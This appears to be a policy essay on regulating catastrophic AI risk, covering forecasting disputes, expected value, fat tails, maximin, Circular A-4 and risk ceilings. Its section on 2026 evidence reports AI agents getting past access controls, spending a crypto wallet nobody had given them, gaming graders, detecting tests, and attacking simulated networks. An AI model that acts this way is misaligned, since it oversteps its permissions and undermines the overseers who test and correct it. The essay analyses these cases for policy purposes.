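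Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are biased upwards. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They mention that other biases could lower the estimates but don't examine them, because they think those who want to restrict freedom have to prove their case.

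They still favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and they approve of forecasting more measurable things, such as AI's effects on the economy. They reject restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

### Tokson's reply

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) asks readers to imagine a regulator whose scientists warn that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians. The scientists can't give a precise probability, but most researchers in the field share their view. Few people would want the regulator to wait for a precise figure. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities, and Tokson argues that if governments were barred from acting on beliefs that reasonable people reject, a large share of existing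 law would be invalid.

Tokson also thinks the estimates have a stronger basis than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. Extinction would require several steps, each with some precedent. Developers would have to build AI systems more capable than people, which they have already done in narrow areas such as chess. The systems would have to act against human interests, as one did when it learned that the fastest way to sort data was to delete it. They would then have to destroy humans, the less capable species, much as humans and invasive animals have destroyed other species. Tokson suggests estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the probabilities.

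The chance that all three steps happen is the product of their probabilities, provided each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If one person gives every step 10% and another gives every step 50%, their totals are 0.1% and 12.5%. Breaking the problem into steps shows where people disagree and what evidence might change their minds, but it doesn't produce a reliable total. For example, proof that AI systems often disobey their developers should raise anyone's estimate of the second step, but estimates of the third would still depend on weak analogies with invasive species.

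Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 3% or 10% as a measurement. Tokson partly concedes this by calling the 10% figure experts' best guess. He relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. Most AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a much lower probability.

But unreliable estimates don't by themselves show that governments shouldn't restrict AI. A reader of the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if we know so little. Ignorance is no better an argument for leaving developers alone than for stopping them. To argue against restrictions on the basis of unreliable estimates, we also need the principle that those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That is a respectable political view, but people can reject it and still accept everything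 Narayanan and Kapoor say about forecasting.

Tokson favours maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and says it applies when a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion can accept that rule and still oppose every bill, so Tokson still needs a rough probability.

How good the estimate must be depends on what the law would do. Stopping the training of new models would be an extremely expensive mistake if the risk turned out to be tiny, and estimates that vary by a factor of a hundred are a bad basis for that decision. Requiring a few large companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents costs much less. Officials would also learn about ordinary security failures, so the requirement may satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Their argument is also weaker for catastrophes short of extinction.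 A billion-dollar cyberattack has a reference class, because criminals and governments have been attacking computer networks for decades. Existing estimates are therefore good enough to justify a law like SB 53, but they don't by themselves justify halting AI development.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

Officials who wait to learn more risk serious harm, while acting early risks bad rules. This dilemma is behind the Carnegie Endowment's case for SB 53. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call it the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

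Waiting is less attractive because the evidence may not improve. Bengio and colleagues find that testing has become less reliable in one important way, because models more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Some AI companies have already had to decide without good evidence. In 2025 several released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon, although nobody had shown that they would.

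The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes policies that bring in safeguards once new evidence of risk appears from policies that require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. If testers can't establish whether a new model would help someone make a weapon, the developer can release it under the first kind of policy but not under the second. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

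Stephen Casper and his co-authors warned in 2025 that demanding evidence before acting can itself bias policy. An unprecedented disaster has no victims or statistics beforehand, so a government that acted only on documented harm would tend to neglect such risks, whatever their size. Companies also hold much of the relevant evidence, and they may lose money if it leads to regulation.

This reasoning has limits, because it would apply equally well to an invented danger. A lack of evidence for a disaster is not a reason to expect one. The reasoning is a better argument for laws that produce evidence, such as compulsory incident reports, than for laws that assume the danger is real.

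### What the evidence of 2026 adds

Since Tokson wrote, some evidence has emerged on individual steps towards a disaster. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one that was small and weakly defended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models have now completed attacks on the institute's hardest network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that a technical fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

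The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which is a measured frequency. If the attempts were independent, we can be about 95% confident that it would beat this network at least 78% of the time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

The event AISI measured falls far short of a catastrophe. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In a report written before these tests, AISI noted that its simulated networks also impose no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, an alert might get the intruder locked out within minutes. Someone planning a billion-dollar attack would also have to get past the safeguards, find a valuable enough target, and do the damage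 faster than its owners could repair it.

Tests on real products show a smaller but still large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level.

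OpenAI's incident reports concern a different step, whether models do things their developers never authorised. The company set up a disclosure page after its agents hacked the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, it published six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October, the page listed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

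In one of them, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. The site blocked its first request, and the model got around the access controls. The question of whether this was ethical came up several times in its written reasoning before it went ahead. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it, reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned", and spent some of them to complete its task. This happened on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

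Yoshua Bengio thinks training may explain some of this behaviour. If the program that scores a model's work doesn't detect cheating, it rewards the cheating, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again. In the hospital case, the AI grader marked some of the answers correct. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and blocked models from the live internet during training and testing.

These incidents are much better evidence of disobedience than the misbehaving chatbots Tokson could cite in 2024. They also show that a developer can take months to notice. But to calculate a rate, we would need OpenAI to say how many tasks its models attempted and estimate how many incidents it missed. If the models attempted a million tasks, 19 incidents would be about one in 50,000. If OpenAI caught only a tenth of the incidents, the true rate would be ten times higher. We also can't infer the rate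 of enormous incidents from the rate of small ones, especially if the distribution has a fat tail, in which rare extreme events account for much of the total harm.

The two kinds of evidence are more worrying together, because a model that can break into a hardened network and sometimes bypasses access controls to finish a task could carry out a damaging cyberattack that nobody ordered. That makes a disaster near California's billion-dollar threshold considerably more plausible than it was a year ago. We can learn much less from this evidence about how such an attack could kill a million people, let alone everyone. Saeri and colleagues finished their survey before any of these results, so their 21% for weapons and cyberattacks doesn't reflect them.

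### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

Experts asked about "weapons and cyberattacks" may each have a different event in mind. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose asking about specific stories instead. They think AI is a harder problem than most risks governments regulate. When regulators assess a new drug, they already know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how likely it is. With AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong, and people tend to assume that nothing will be worse than what has already happened.

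Their model is an exercise from the US government's terrorism insurance programme. Officials asked insurers to imagine a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb explodes at a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive caesium. They specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and asked each insurer what it would lose.

For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story, such as a terrorist using a model to help make a nerve agent and releasing it on the New York subway. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would estimate how likely the story is to happen over a given period and how much it would cost, and would revise their estimates as real events happened. The agency would combine the estimates with earlier ones, publish the story and the result, and then start another story.

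The simplest mathematics comes from insurance. If *N* disasters happen in a period, costing *Z₁*, *Z₂* and so on, the total loss is *Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N*. In the basic model, the expected loss is the expected number of disasters multiplied by the average cost of one. Suppose underwriters expect one kind of disaster once in 200 years at a cost of $300 billion, and another once in 1,000 years at a cost of $2 trillion. The expected loss is then $1.5 billion a year from the first and $2 billion from the second, or $3.5 billion in total, provided the two scenarios describe separate events.

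Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, so that people don't judge how believable their own stories are. They also want each story to show where someone could have prevented the disaster, which would help a legislator more than the Delphi averages do. If the laboratory in the nerve agent story would prevent the disaster by checking who is using its equipment, a rule for laboratories might work better than a rule for AI developers. The stories would also partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for explanations, because anyone could read one and dispute a particular step.

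The probabilities would still be degrees of belief. The Atlanta exercise mainly asked insurers how much they would lose, which they can work out from their policies, but the dispute over AI is mainly about how likely the disaster is. Underwriters usually estimate likelihood from past claims, and they would have none for this disaster. They would also lose nothing by being wrong unless they sold insurance against it.

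Detail is also a problem, because the chance of a bomb at that exact corner at that exact time is practically zero, and a government needs to know the chance of any similar attack. Somebody has to decide how many possible attacks each story represents, and changing that number from ten to a thousand would multiply the estimated risk by a hundred. Publishing realistic plans for disasters could also give attackers ideas. The total would leave out disasters nobody had thought of, so the true risk would be higher even if the underwriters priced every story perfectly.

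## Weighing a small chance of disaster against certain harm

Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, a government would still have to decide how much a small chance of disaster matters compared with harm that is sure to happen. Economists usually compare the two by expected value. They multiply the size of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If outcomes that would kill *d₁*, *d₂* and so on have probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, the expected number of deaths is *p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + ...*

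### One budget, two programmes

Suppose an agency can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A prevents 40 deaths a year with near certainty, perhaps by getting hospitals to fix faulty diagnostic software. Programme B cuts the yearly chance of an AI disaster that would kill 1 million people from 0.1% to 0.09%. Expected deaths from the disaster fall from 1,000 a year to 900, so B averts 100 expected deaths a year, compared with A's 40.

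B will probably never save anyone, though. It has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the disaster each year, or about 0.5% over 50 years, while A would save 2,000 people in that time. An official who goes by expected value considers a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a million people exactly as good as saving 100 people for certain.

The ranking also depends on the probabilities. If both are ten times lower, B cuts the chance from 0.01% to 0.009% and averts only 10 expected deaths a year, so A is four times better. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by more than a factor of ten.

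The agency can get round some of this by asking how large a reduction B would need to match A. The answer is 40 divided by 1 million, or 0.004 percentage points a year. This is called break-even analysis. How demanding that target is depends on the risk at the start:

| Yearly chance of the disaster without B | Share of the risk B must remove to match A |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 4% |
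| 0.01% | 40% |
| 0.004% | 100% |

If the risk is below 0.004%, B can't match A even if it removes all the risk. A regulator may find the break-even figure easier to judge than the probability, because she only has to decide whether B falls above or below it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 0.1% can both choose B if they think it would remove more than 4% of the risk. Someone who puts it at 0.001% should choose A however good B is, so there is no point in arguing with that person about B's design.

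US agencies often use break-even analysis when they can't measure a rule's benefits. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, collected many examples. *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a reply to Sunstein in the *California Law Review*, discusses his suggestion that agencies borrow benchmarks from other regulations. One benchmark is the value of a statistical life, the amount an agency counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death, then about $9 million. At that value, A is worth $360 million a year.

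Break-even analysis still requires some idea of how much of the risk B would remove. Knowing that B must remove 4% to break even doesn't help officials much if they can't say whether it would remove 1% or 50%. The example also assumes that the disaster kills 1 million people, but a real one could kill fifty people or everyone.

### Fat tails

A distribution has a fat tail if extreme events are common enough to dominate the average. Deaths in pandemics and wars have fat-tailed distributions. Heights do not. The average American man is 5 ft 9 and the tallest person ever recorded was 8 ft 11, so extreme heights barely affect the average. Phillips-Robins shows that share prices behave differently from heights. Between 1871 and 2021, the S&P 500's best month was a rise of 50.3% and its worst a fall of 26.4%. If monthly changes had followed the bell-shaped normal distribution, as heights roughly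 do, the most extreme months would have been about +16% and −15%.

Very rare disasters can account for much of the expected death toll, depending on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get deadlier. Suppose a disaster that kills 1,000 people happens every 10 years, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster five times as rare. Disasters that kill 1,000 people would cause 100 expected deaths a year, those that kill 10,000 would cause 200, and those that kill 100,000 would cause 400. A disaster that kills 1 billion people would happen only once in about 156,000 years, but it would account for 6,400 expected deaths a year, about half the total up to that size. If each tenfold increase instead made disasters 20 times as rare, those that killed 1 billion people would account for fewer than two expected deaths a year.

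It would be hard to tell from experience which of these worlds we live in. Over a century, we would expect about ten of the smallest disasters in either world. We would expect two of the next size in the first world, while the second would have a 50–50 chance of one, so luck could easily make the two worlds look the same.

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman found the same difficulty in climate science. His *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) compares two probability curves for how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C, the outcomes scientists know most about. But the fat-tailed curve gives a 1.4% chance of at least 10°C, about 20,000 times the chance under the normal curve, which is less than one in a million.

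A fat tail doesn't always change a decision. William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, gives the example of a building code in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). Suppose officials plan for an earthquake with a 1% chance of happening each year and decide that nobody may build within 100 metres of the fault. They then repeat the analysis for rarer and stronger earthquakes. If the best distance stays near 100 metres, they can ignore the tail. If it rises but eventually settles, they need to include the tail. If it rises to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, without ever settling, expected value gives them no best policy.

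### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" describes conditions under which a cost-benefit calculation has no finite answer. It starts from the common assumption that an extra dollar matters more to the poor than to the rich. Let *C* be society's future consumption, with today's level set at 1. Economists often take the value of one extra unit to be *C^−η*, where *η* measures how much people dislike risk. If *η* is 2, a society reduced to a tenth of today's consumption would value an extra unit 100 times as much as we do.

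Let *Y* be the logarithm of *C*, so that the value of the extra unit is *e^(−ηY)*. In a very bad future, *Y* is a large negative number. If *Y* follows a normal distribution and we know its spread, then as futures get worse, their probability falls faster than the value of the extra unit rises, so the expected value is finite.

In practice, we have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) assumes that we start without favouring any particular spread and then learn from *n* observations. Our uncertainty about the spread makes the tails fatter than a normal distribution's, so the probability of an extreme *Y* falls only about as fast as *|Y|^−(n+k)*, where *k* reflects what we knew beforehand. The value of the extra unit grows exponentially, which eventually outpaces this decline,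 so its expected value is infinite for any finite number of observations.

Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost everything today for a little more consumption in the worst futures. Weitzman doesn't take it literally. He sets a floor on consumption, *D*, below which civilisation ends, and ties it to *λ*, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own end:

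*D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))*

If *λ* is 100, people would want about 1% more consumption to accept an extra 0.01% chance of civilisation ending. With *η* at 2, the floor is then about 1% of today's consumption, or about 0.1% if *λ* is 1,000. The formal theorem is that the expected value of the extra unit grows without limit as *λ* does. That value is finite for any given *λ*, but it depends on how much we would pay to save civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure.

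Nordhaus points out that the theorem needs two strong assumptions. The distribution must have a fat enough tail, and utility (the economist's measure of well-being) must also fall to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. In his simplified version, the probability of ending up near a very low consumption level *c* shrinks like *c^k*, where his own *k* sets how fat the tail is. The expected loss is finite as long as *k* + 2 is greater than *η*. For example, it is finite when *η* is 2.5 and *k* is 1.5, but infinite when *η* is 3.5 and *k* is 1.

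He also thinks the second assumption is absurd. Under Weitzman's original assumptions, we should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of it hitting the Earth were one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies don't behave like that, and it is hard to see why they should. Nordhaus also looked at past collapses in national consumption and found that the tail of their distribution was not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

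His most useful objection for a regulator is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If the worst asteroids are too big to deflect, they shouldn't affect how much we spend on deflection, however terrible they are. Similarly, a rule requiring AI companies to report incidents might prevent many cyberattacks but do nothing about a system that hides its intentions until it is too powerful to stop. In that case, an agency shouldn't credit the rule with reducing the risk of extinction.

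I think Nordhaus wins the argument about infinity, since extinction limits how much people can lose. But Weitzman is still right in practice that an analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes, or assumes they would be mild, may get a very different answer from one who includes them. In the standard climate model Weitzman criticises, warming of 10°C reduces world output by only 19%. If that happened in two centuries, it would be like the economy growing at 1.9% a year instead of 2%. An analyst who assumes losses this small will find that extreme warming matters little, however likely it is.

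### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Even if the possible loss is limited, a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh everything else. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at no less than $600 trillion, so cutting its probability by one in a million would be worth at least $600 million. Valuing the lives of 8 billion people at $9 million each makes the same cut worth $72 billion. If we also count everyone who might live in the future, the total has no obvious limit.

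Posner gives the example of a particle accelerator that some scientists suggested had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that could collapse the whole planet into a very dense ball. If extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone might seem to justify a ban. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. In one version, "Pascal's Mugging", someone gets whatever they want by threatening a large enough harm.

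Fanaticism is harder to reject than it looks. Most people would prefer a 99.999% chance of saving a million people to the certainty of saving one. They would probably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people, and then make the same trade again. If each step multiplies the probability by 0.99999, after about 460,000 steps there is only a 1% chance of saving anyone, and the steps can continue until the chance is as small as you like. Anyone who rejects the end of this series has to say which step was wrong.

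Phillips-Robins's practical answer is that bigger claims deserve more suspicion. Suppose you give a 1% chance to the claim that a programme would save 1,000 people, but only a one in 10 million chance to the claim that it would save a million. The first claim is worth 10 expected lives and the second only 0.1. If your trust falls by a larger factor than the claimed benefit grows, exaggerating the benefit makes a programme look worse.

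This is a good defence against someone who invents a disaster, but it is less useful against a forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% or more, which isn't tiny by the standards of public safety. Still, any particular law might reduce that chance by only a tiny amount, and the agency needs to know that amount. A supporter of a bill therefore has to estimate how much of the 1% the bill would remove.

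### Planning for the worst case

Some people would rather not multiply by such doubtful probabilities. A regulator using maximin can ignore them and compare only the worst outcome of each option. The rule is most attractive under Knightian uncertainty, when people can imagine the outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. According to the abstract of *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein thinks such uncertainty is real and may apply to AI, but he sees serious problems with using maximin even then.

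A regulator who strictly followed maximin would choose programme A. The disaster can still happen under either programme. If it does, 1 million people die under A, while under B the same million die, plus the 40 whom A would have saved. B makes the disaster less likely, but maximin ignores probability. Maximin favours protection against catastrophe only when an option removes the catastrophe altogether or makes it less severe, as an effective worldwide ban might.

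Maximin can also lead to terrible decisions. Phillips-Robins imagines a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term flaw that the trials missed. Suppose the drug would save 5,000 people, and the flaw would kill 2 million. The expected loss from the flaw is 20 deaths, yet a regulator following maximin would reject the drug.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but attractive under four conditions. In two of them, ordinary benefit-cost analysis, which compares a regulation's expected benefits and costs in a common unit, would already favour eliminating the worst case, either because it is fairly likely or because it is bad enough to matter despite being improbable. The other two are fat tails and Knightian uncertainty, and someone worried about AI could plausibly claim either.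 Sunstein warns, however, that the rule becomes much harder to defend when avoiding the worst case means giving up very large benefits.

Maximin is one version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against a serious threat before anyone has established its probability. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects the principle's strongest form, under which anyone whose activity creates a possible risk must prove that the activity is safe, and governments must regulate even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

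The main objection to the precautionary principle, set out in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, is that it forbids every course of action, including inaction. The paper's first example is arsenic in drinking water. Under the worst assumptions, the old limit might have led to more than 100 deaths a year. But if a stricter limit made tap water so expensive that some households dug their own wells, they might end up drinking more arsenic. Similarly, a ban on advanced AI models might prevent an engineered pandemic, or it might delay the vaccine for a natural one.

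In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein proposes a narrower principle for catastrophes. He argues that governments should take special care with disastrous outcomes even when they can't estimate the probability reliably, and that it can make sense to pay more than expected value would justify, as people do when they buy insurance. They should still compare the cost of each precaution with what it achieves, and check that it doesn't create a comparable danger. Under this principle, a regulator could choose B over A even if B averted slightly fewer than 40 expected deaths, but she couldn't ban a technology just because someone had described a way for it to kill everyone.

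*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends regulating particular uses of AI instead of applying frameworks based on precaution, on the grounds that these suit older kinds of AI better than models like ChatGPT. That would work for a diagnostic tool, but it is less clear which use a regulator would pick to prevent a terrorist from getting help with a pathogen from a general-purpose model.

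### Benefit-cost analysis or maximin

Tokson, who favours maximin for AI, rejects both leaving companies alone and waiting to see what happens. He thinks a rule is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, and he describes California's vetoed bill SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction.

But SB 1047 would have made a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out, so strict maximin doesn't support it any more than it supports programme B. Tokson's position is closer to Sunstein's narrower principle. He also accepts that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers estimated that the uncertain benefits of the innovation it prevented outweighed the uncertain harms. Making that estimate amounts to a rough benefit-cost analysis.

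Phillips-Robins argues that agencies should begin with benefit-cost analysis, however uncertain the numbers, because officials can't avoid relying on probabilities. A New Yorker may say that nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but if she still takes the train, she must think the chance is small. A regulator who does nothing about a risk is also making a bet. Phillips-Robins also rejects reserving maximin for plausible threats, since officials would have to estimate probabilities to decide which threats qualify, and they might as well use those estimates to compare costs and benefits.

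This argument proves a little less than he wants. The passenger's choice shows that she thinks the chance of an attack is below some level, but not what she thinks the chance is. Similarly, an agency that picks B over A to save the most expected lives need only believe that B cuts the yearly risk by more than 0.004 percentage points. Break-even analysis requires only that judgment, so it suits someone who agrees with Phillips-Robins that officials must choose and with Sunstein that they may not know the odds.

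Phillips-Robins doesn't trust the numbers by themselves either. Because of fat tails and fanaticism, he wants officials to use them to indicate which direction to take, and to give a convincing argument in words whenever a rule depends on a small chance of an enormous harm. For programme B, they might explain that testers would catch a model helping novices to grow a virus, that the developer would then block the help, and that most would-be attackers couldn't get it elsewhere. Without such an explanation, the estimated fall from 0.1% to 0.09% is unsupported.

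Relying on explanations is risky because people tend to find a detailed story more believable, even though every added detail makes it less probable. A vivid story about a rogue AI could win more support than a dull one about a badly configured power grid. Phillips-Robins has the better method for choosing between rules, since it lets officials compare a precaution that removes half the risk with one that removes a hundredth. Tokson's argument is more useful against opponents who treat the lack of a precise figure as a reason to do nothing. Phillips-Robins agrees with him on that point, warning against demanding "implausibly definite justifications" for rules on catastrophe.

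### Fairness, future people and second chances

A total of expected deaths or dollars doesn't show who bears the harm. Investors may profit from a new model while its mistakes hurt job applicants and tenants. Analysts can adjust for this by giving more weight to poorer people's losses. If they assume that the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, $100 lost by someone who earns $25,000 counts as much as $400 lost by someone who earns $100,000.

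Some present harms never enter the calculation, because numbers are missing for them as well as for catastrophe. Officials can add up the money people lose to fraud, but there is no agreed monetary value for the harm of losing a job because software penalised your name. Leaving such harms out makes programmes against discrimination look less valuable than they are.

Economists usually discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. At 2% a year, preventing $1 billion of damage a century from now is worth about $138 million today. At 7%, it is worth a little over $1 million. The rate matters much less for a cyberattack five years away, where the benefit keeps about 71% of its value even at 7%, than for extinction, where most of the loss might be the lives of people who would have been born centuries later. Philosophers disagree about whether to count those lives at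 all, and choosing a discount rate does not resolve that disagreement.

Irreversible decisions also need special treatment. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, the numbers that define it. The developer could not recall them once others had copied them. Suppose also that publication has a 90% chance of being harmless and bringing $10 billion of benefits, and a 10% chance of leading to $60 billion of damage. Its expected value would be $9 billion minus $6 billion, or $3 billion, so it would pass an ordinary benefit-cost test.

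Now suppose the developer could wait a year, at a cost of $1 billion in lost benefits, and use a test that reliably showed whether the model was dangerous. It would publish only if the model was safe, for an expected value of $8.1 billion (90% of $9 billion). Waiting is much better than publishing now, even though publishing now is better than never publishing. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value."

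That advantage depends on the test being informative. If it were uninformative and the developer published anyway, the expected value would fall to $2.1 billion and the delay would have been wasted. But the delay would break even if the test caught only 15% of dangerous models and rejected no safe ones. Waiting for test results is less valuable when models can recognise that they are being tested.

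Officials can apply the same reasoning to their own rules and wait before imposing costs that companies could never recover. But laws are usually easier to undo than disasters such as pandemics. Colorado, for example, repealed its 2024 act before anyone had to comply with it.

### Circular A-4

Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing regulations, covers many of these choices for US federal agencies. The original version, from September 2003, normally calls for discount rates of 3% and 7%, and recommends break-even analysis when agencies can't quantify important benefits. In 2022, Phillips-Robins proposed adding guidance on catastrophic and existential risks to the circular, along with an executive order requiring agencies to report on such risks every year.

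The Biden administration issued a new version of Circular A-4 in November 2023. According to Xie's *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the new version set the default discount rate at 2% and recommended ways to give more weight to effects on poorer people. Both changes could have made it easier to justify rules against distant or unequally shared harms.

In *Executive Order 14192* (2025), signed on 31 January, President Trump told the budget office to revoke the new version and bring back the 2003 one, which the office did in February. Benefit-cost analysis has also lost some of its influence. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) notes that experience has increasingly shown the method can support protective rules, though critics once saw it as a tool for deregulation. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025)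 calls an October 2025 memo from the White House's regulatory review office a further setback for the method.

Trump's order also requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and to offset the new rule's costs. Benefits don't count towards the offset. If an AI safety rule cost companies $200 million a year and prevented $2 billion of expected damage, the agency would still have to find $200 million of savings elsewhere. The order exempts regulations on national security and homeland security functions, so an agency might avoid these requirements by issuing the rule on those grounds.

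Circular A-4 applies to rules that federal agencies write, not to laws that legislatures pass. California didn't need to follow it for SB 53, and Congress could pass any of its three current proposals on frontier models without comparing costs and benefits. The circular could still matter if a federal agency had to write the detailed rules.

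## Setting separate limits instead of adding up costs and benefits

A risk ceiling is the maximum probability of a given harm that a regulator will tolerate. A regulator can set one for catastrophe instead of weighing catastrophe and present harms in a single calculation. She first pays for whatever keeps the probability of catastrophe below the ceiling, then spends the rest of her budget on present harms, starting with the programmes that do the most good for the money.

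An agency with a ceiling on the yearly chance of a disaster can choose between programmes without comparing how many deaths each is expected to prevent. For example, it might be able to afford either programme A, which saves 40 lives a year, or programme B, which cuts the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill 1 million people from 0.1% to 0.09%. If the ceiling is 0.09%, the agency must fund B. If the ceiling is 0.1%, it already complies and can fund A.

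Setting a ceiling still involves a trade-off, though, and it can turn out badly. Suppose the risk starts at 0.091% and B would lower it only to 0.09%. B would then avert 10 expected deaths a year and A would avert 40, yet a 0.09% ceiling would require the agency to choose B. Once the agency meets the ceiling, the rule also gives it no reason to reduce the risk further, even if a cheap precaution would halve what remains.

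### Reactors, aircraft and large accidents

Limits of this kind often follow accidents. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* notes that the US introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, after several had failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986, after the inquiry into Three Mile Island recommended them.

According to *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000), the NRC's goal is that, for people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The same percentage applies to cancer deaths. If someone's yearly chance of dying in other accidents is 1 in 2,000, the reactor should add at most 1 in 2 million.

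Nobody can observe a risk that small, so the NRC also uses a benchmark for an earlier step, severe damage to the reactor core, which should happen no more than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Core damage does not necessarily kill anyone, because the thick concrete and steel building around the reactor is meant to hold the radioactive material in. According to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, the matching figure for a large, early release of that material is once in 100,000 years.

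These figures are less binding than they look. Travers, then the NRC's executive director for operations, described the goals as "not limits, but something to strive to attain", and the commissioners had told staff in 1990 not to use them for individual licensing decisions. When the NRC's advisers wanted to make the core-damage benchmark a fundamental goal, industry representatives objected that this would create a much stricter standard. The advocacy group Public Citizen worried instead that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules. An NRC transcript records that the commissioners rejected the advisers' proposal.

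The advisers also suggested having two numbers instead of one. The NRC would act immediately above an upper limit, weigh the costs and benefits of further improvements between that limit and a lower goal, and do nothing below the goal. Travers replied that the rules for upgrading existing plants already worked in a similar way. British nuclear regulators use two numbers explicitly. They consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, many safety regulators require the operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

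American nuclear regulation is becoming more flexible. Under the NRC's new Part 53 licensing rules, applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) by the law firm K&L Gates. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its radiation rules while keeping the exposure limits, according to *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) in Nuclear News.

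The limit for aviation is much lower, partly because it covers a much shorter period. In the US, the chance of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At exactly that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the one-in-a-billion figure in a survey of safety limits.

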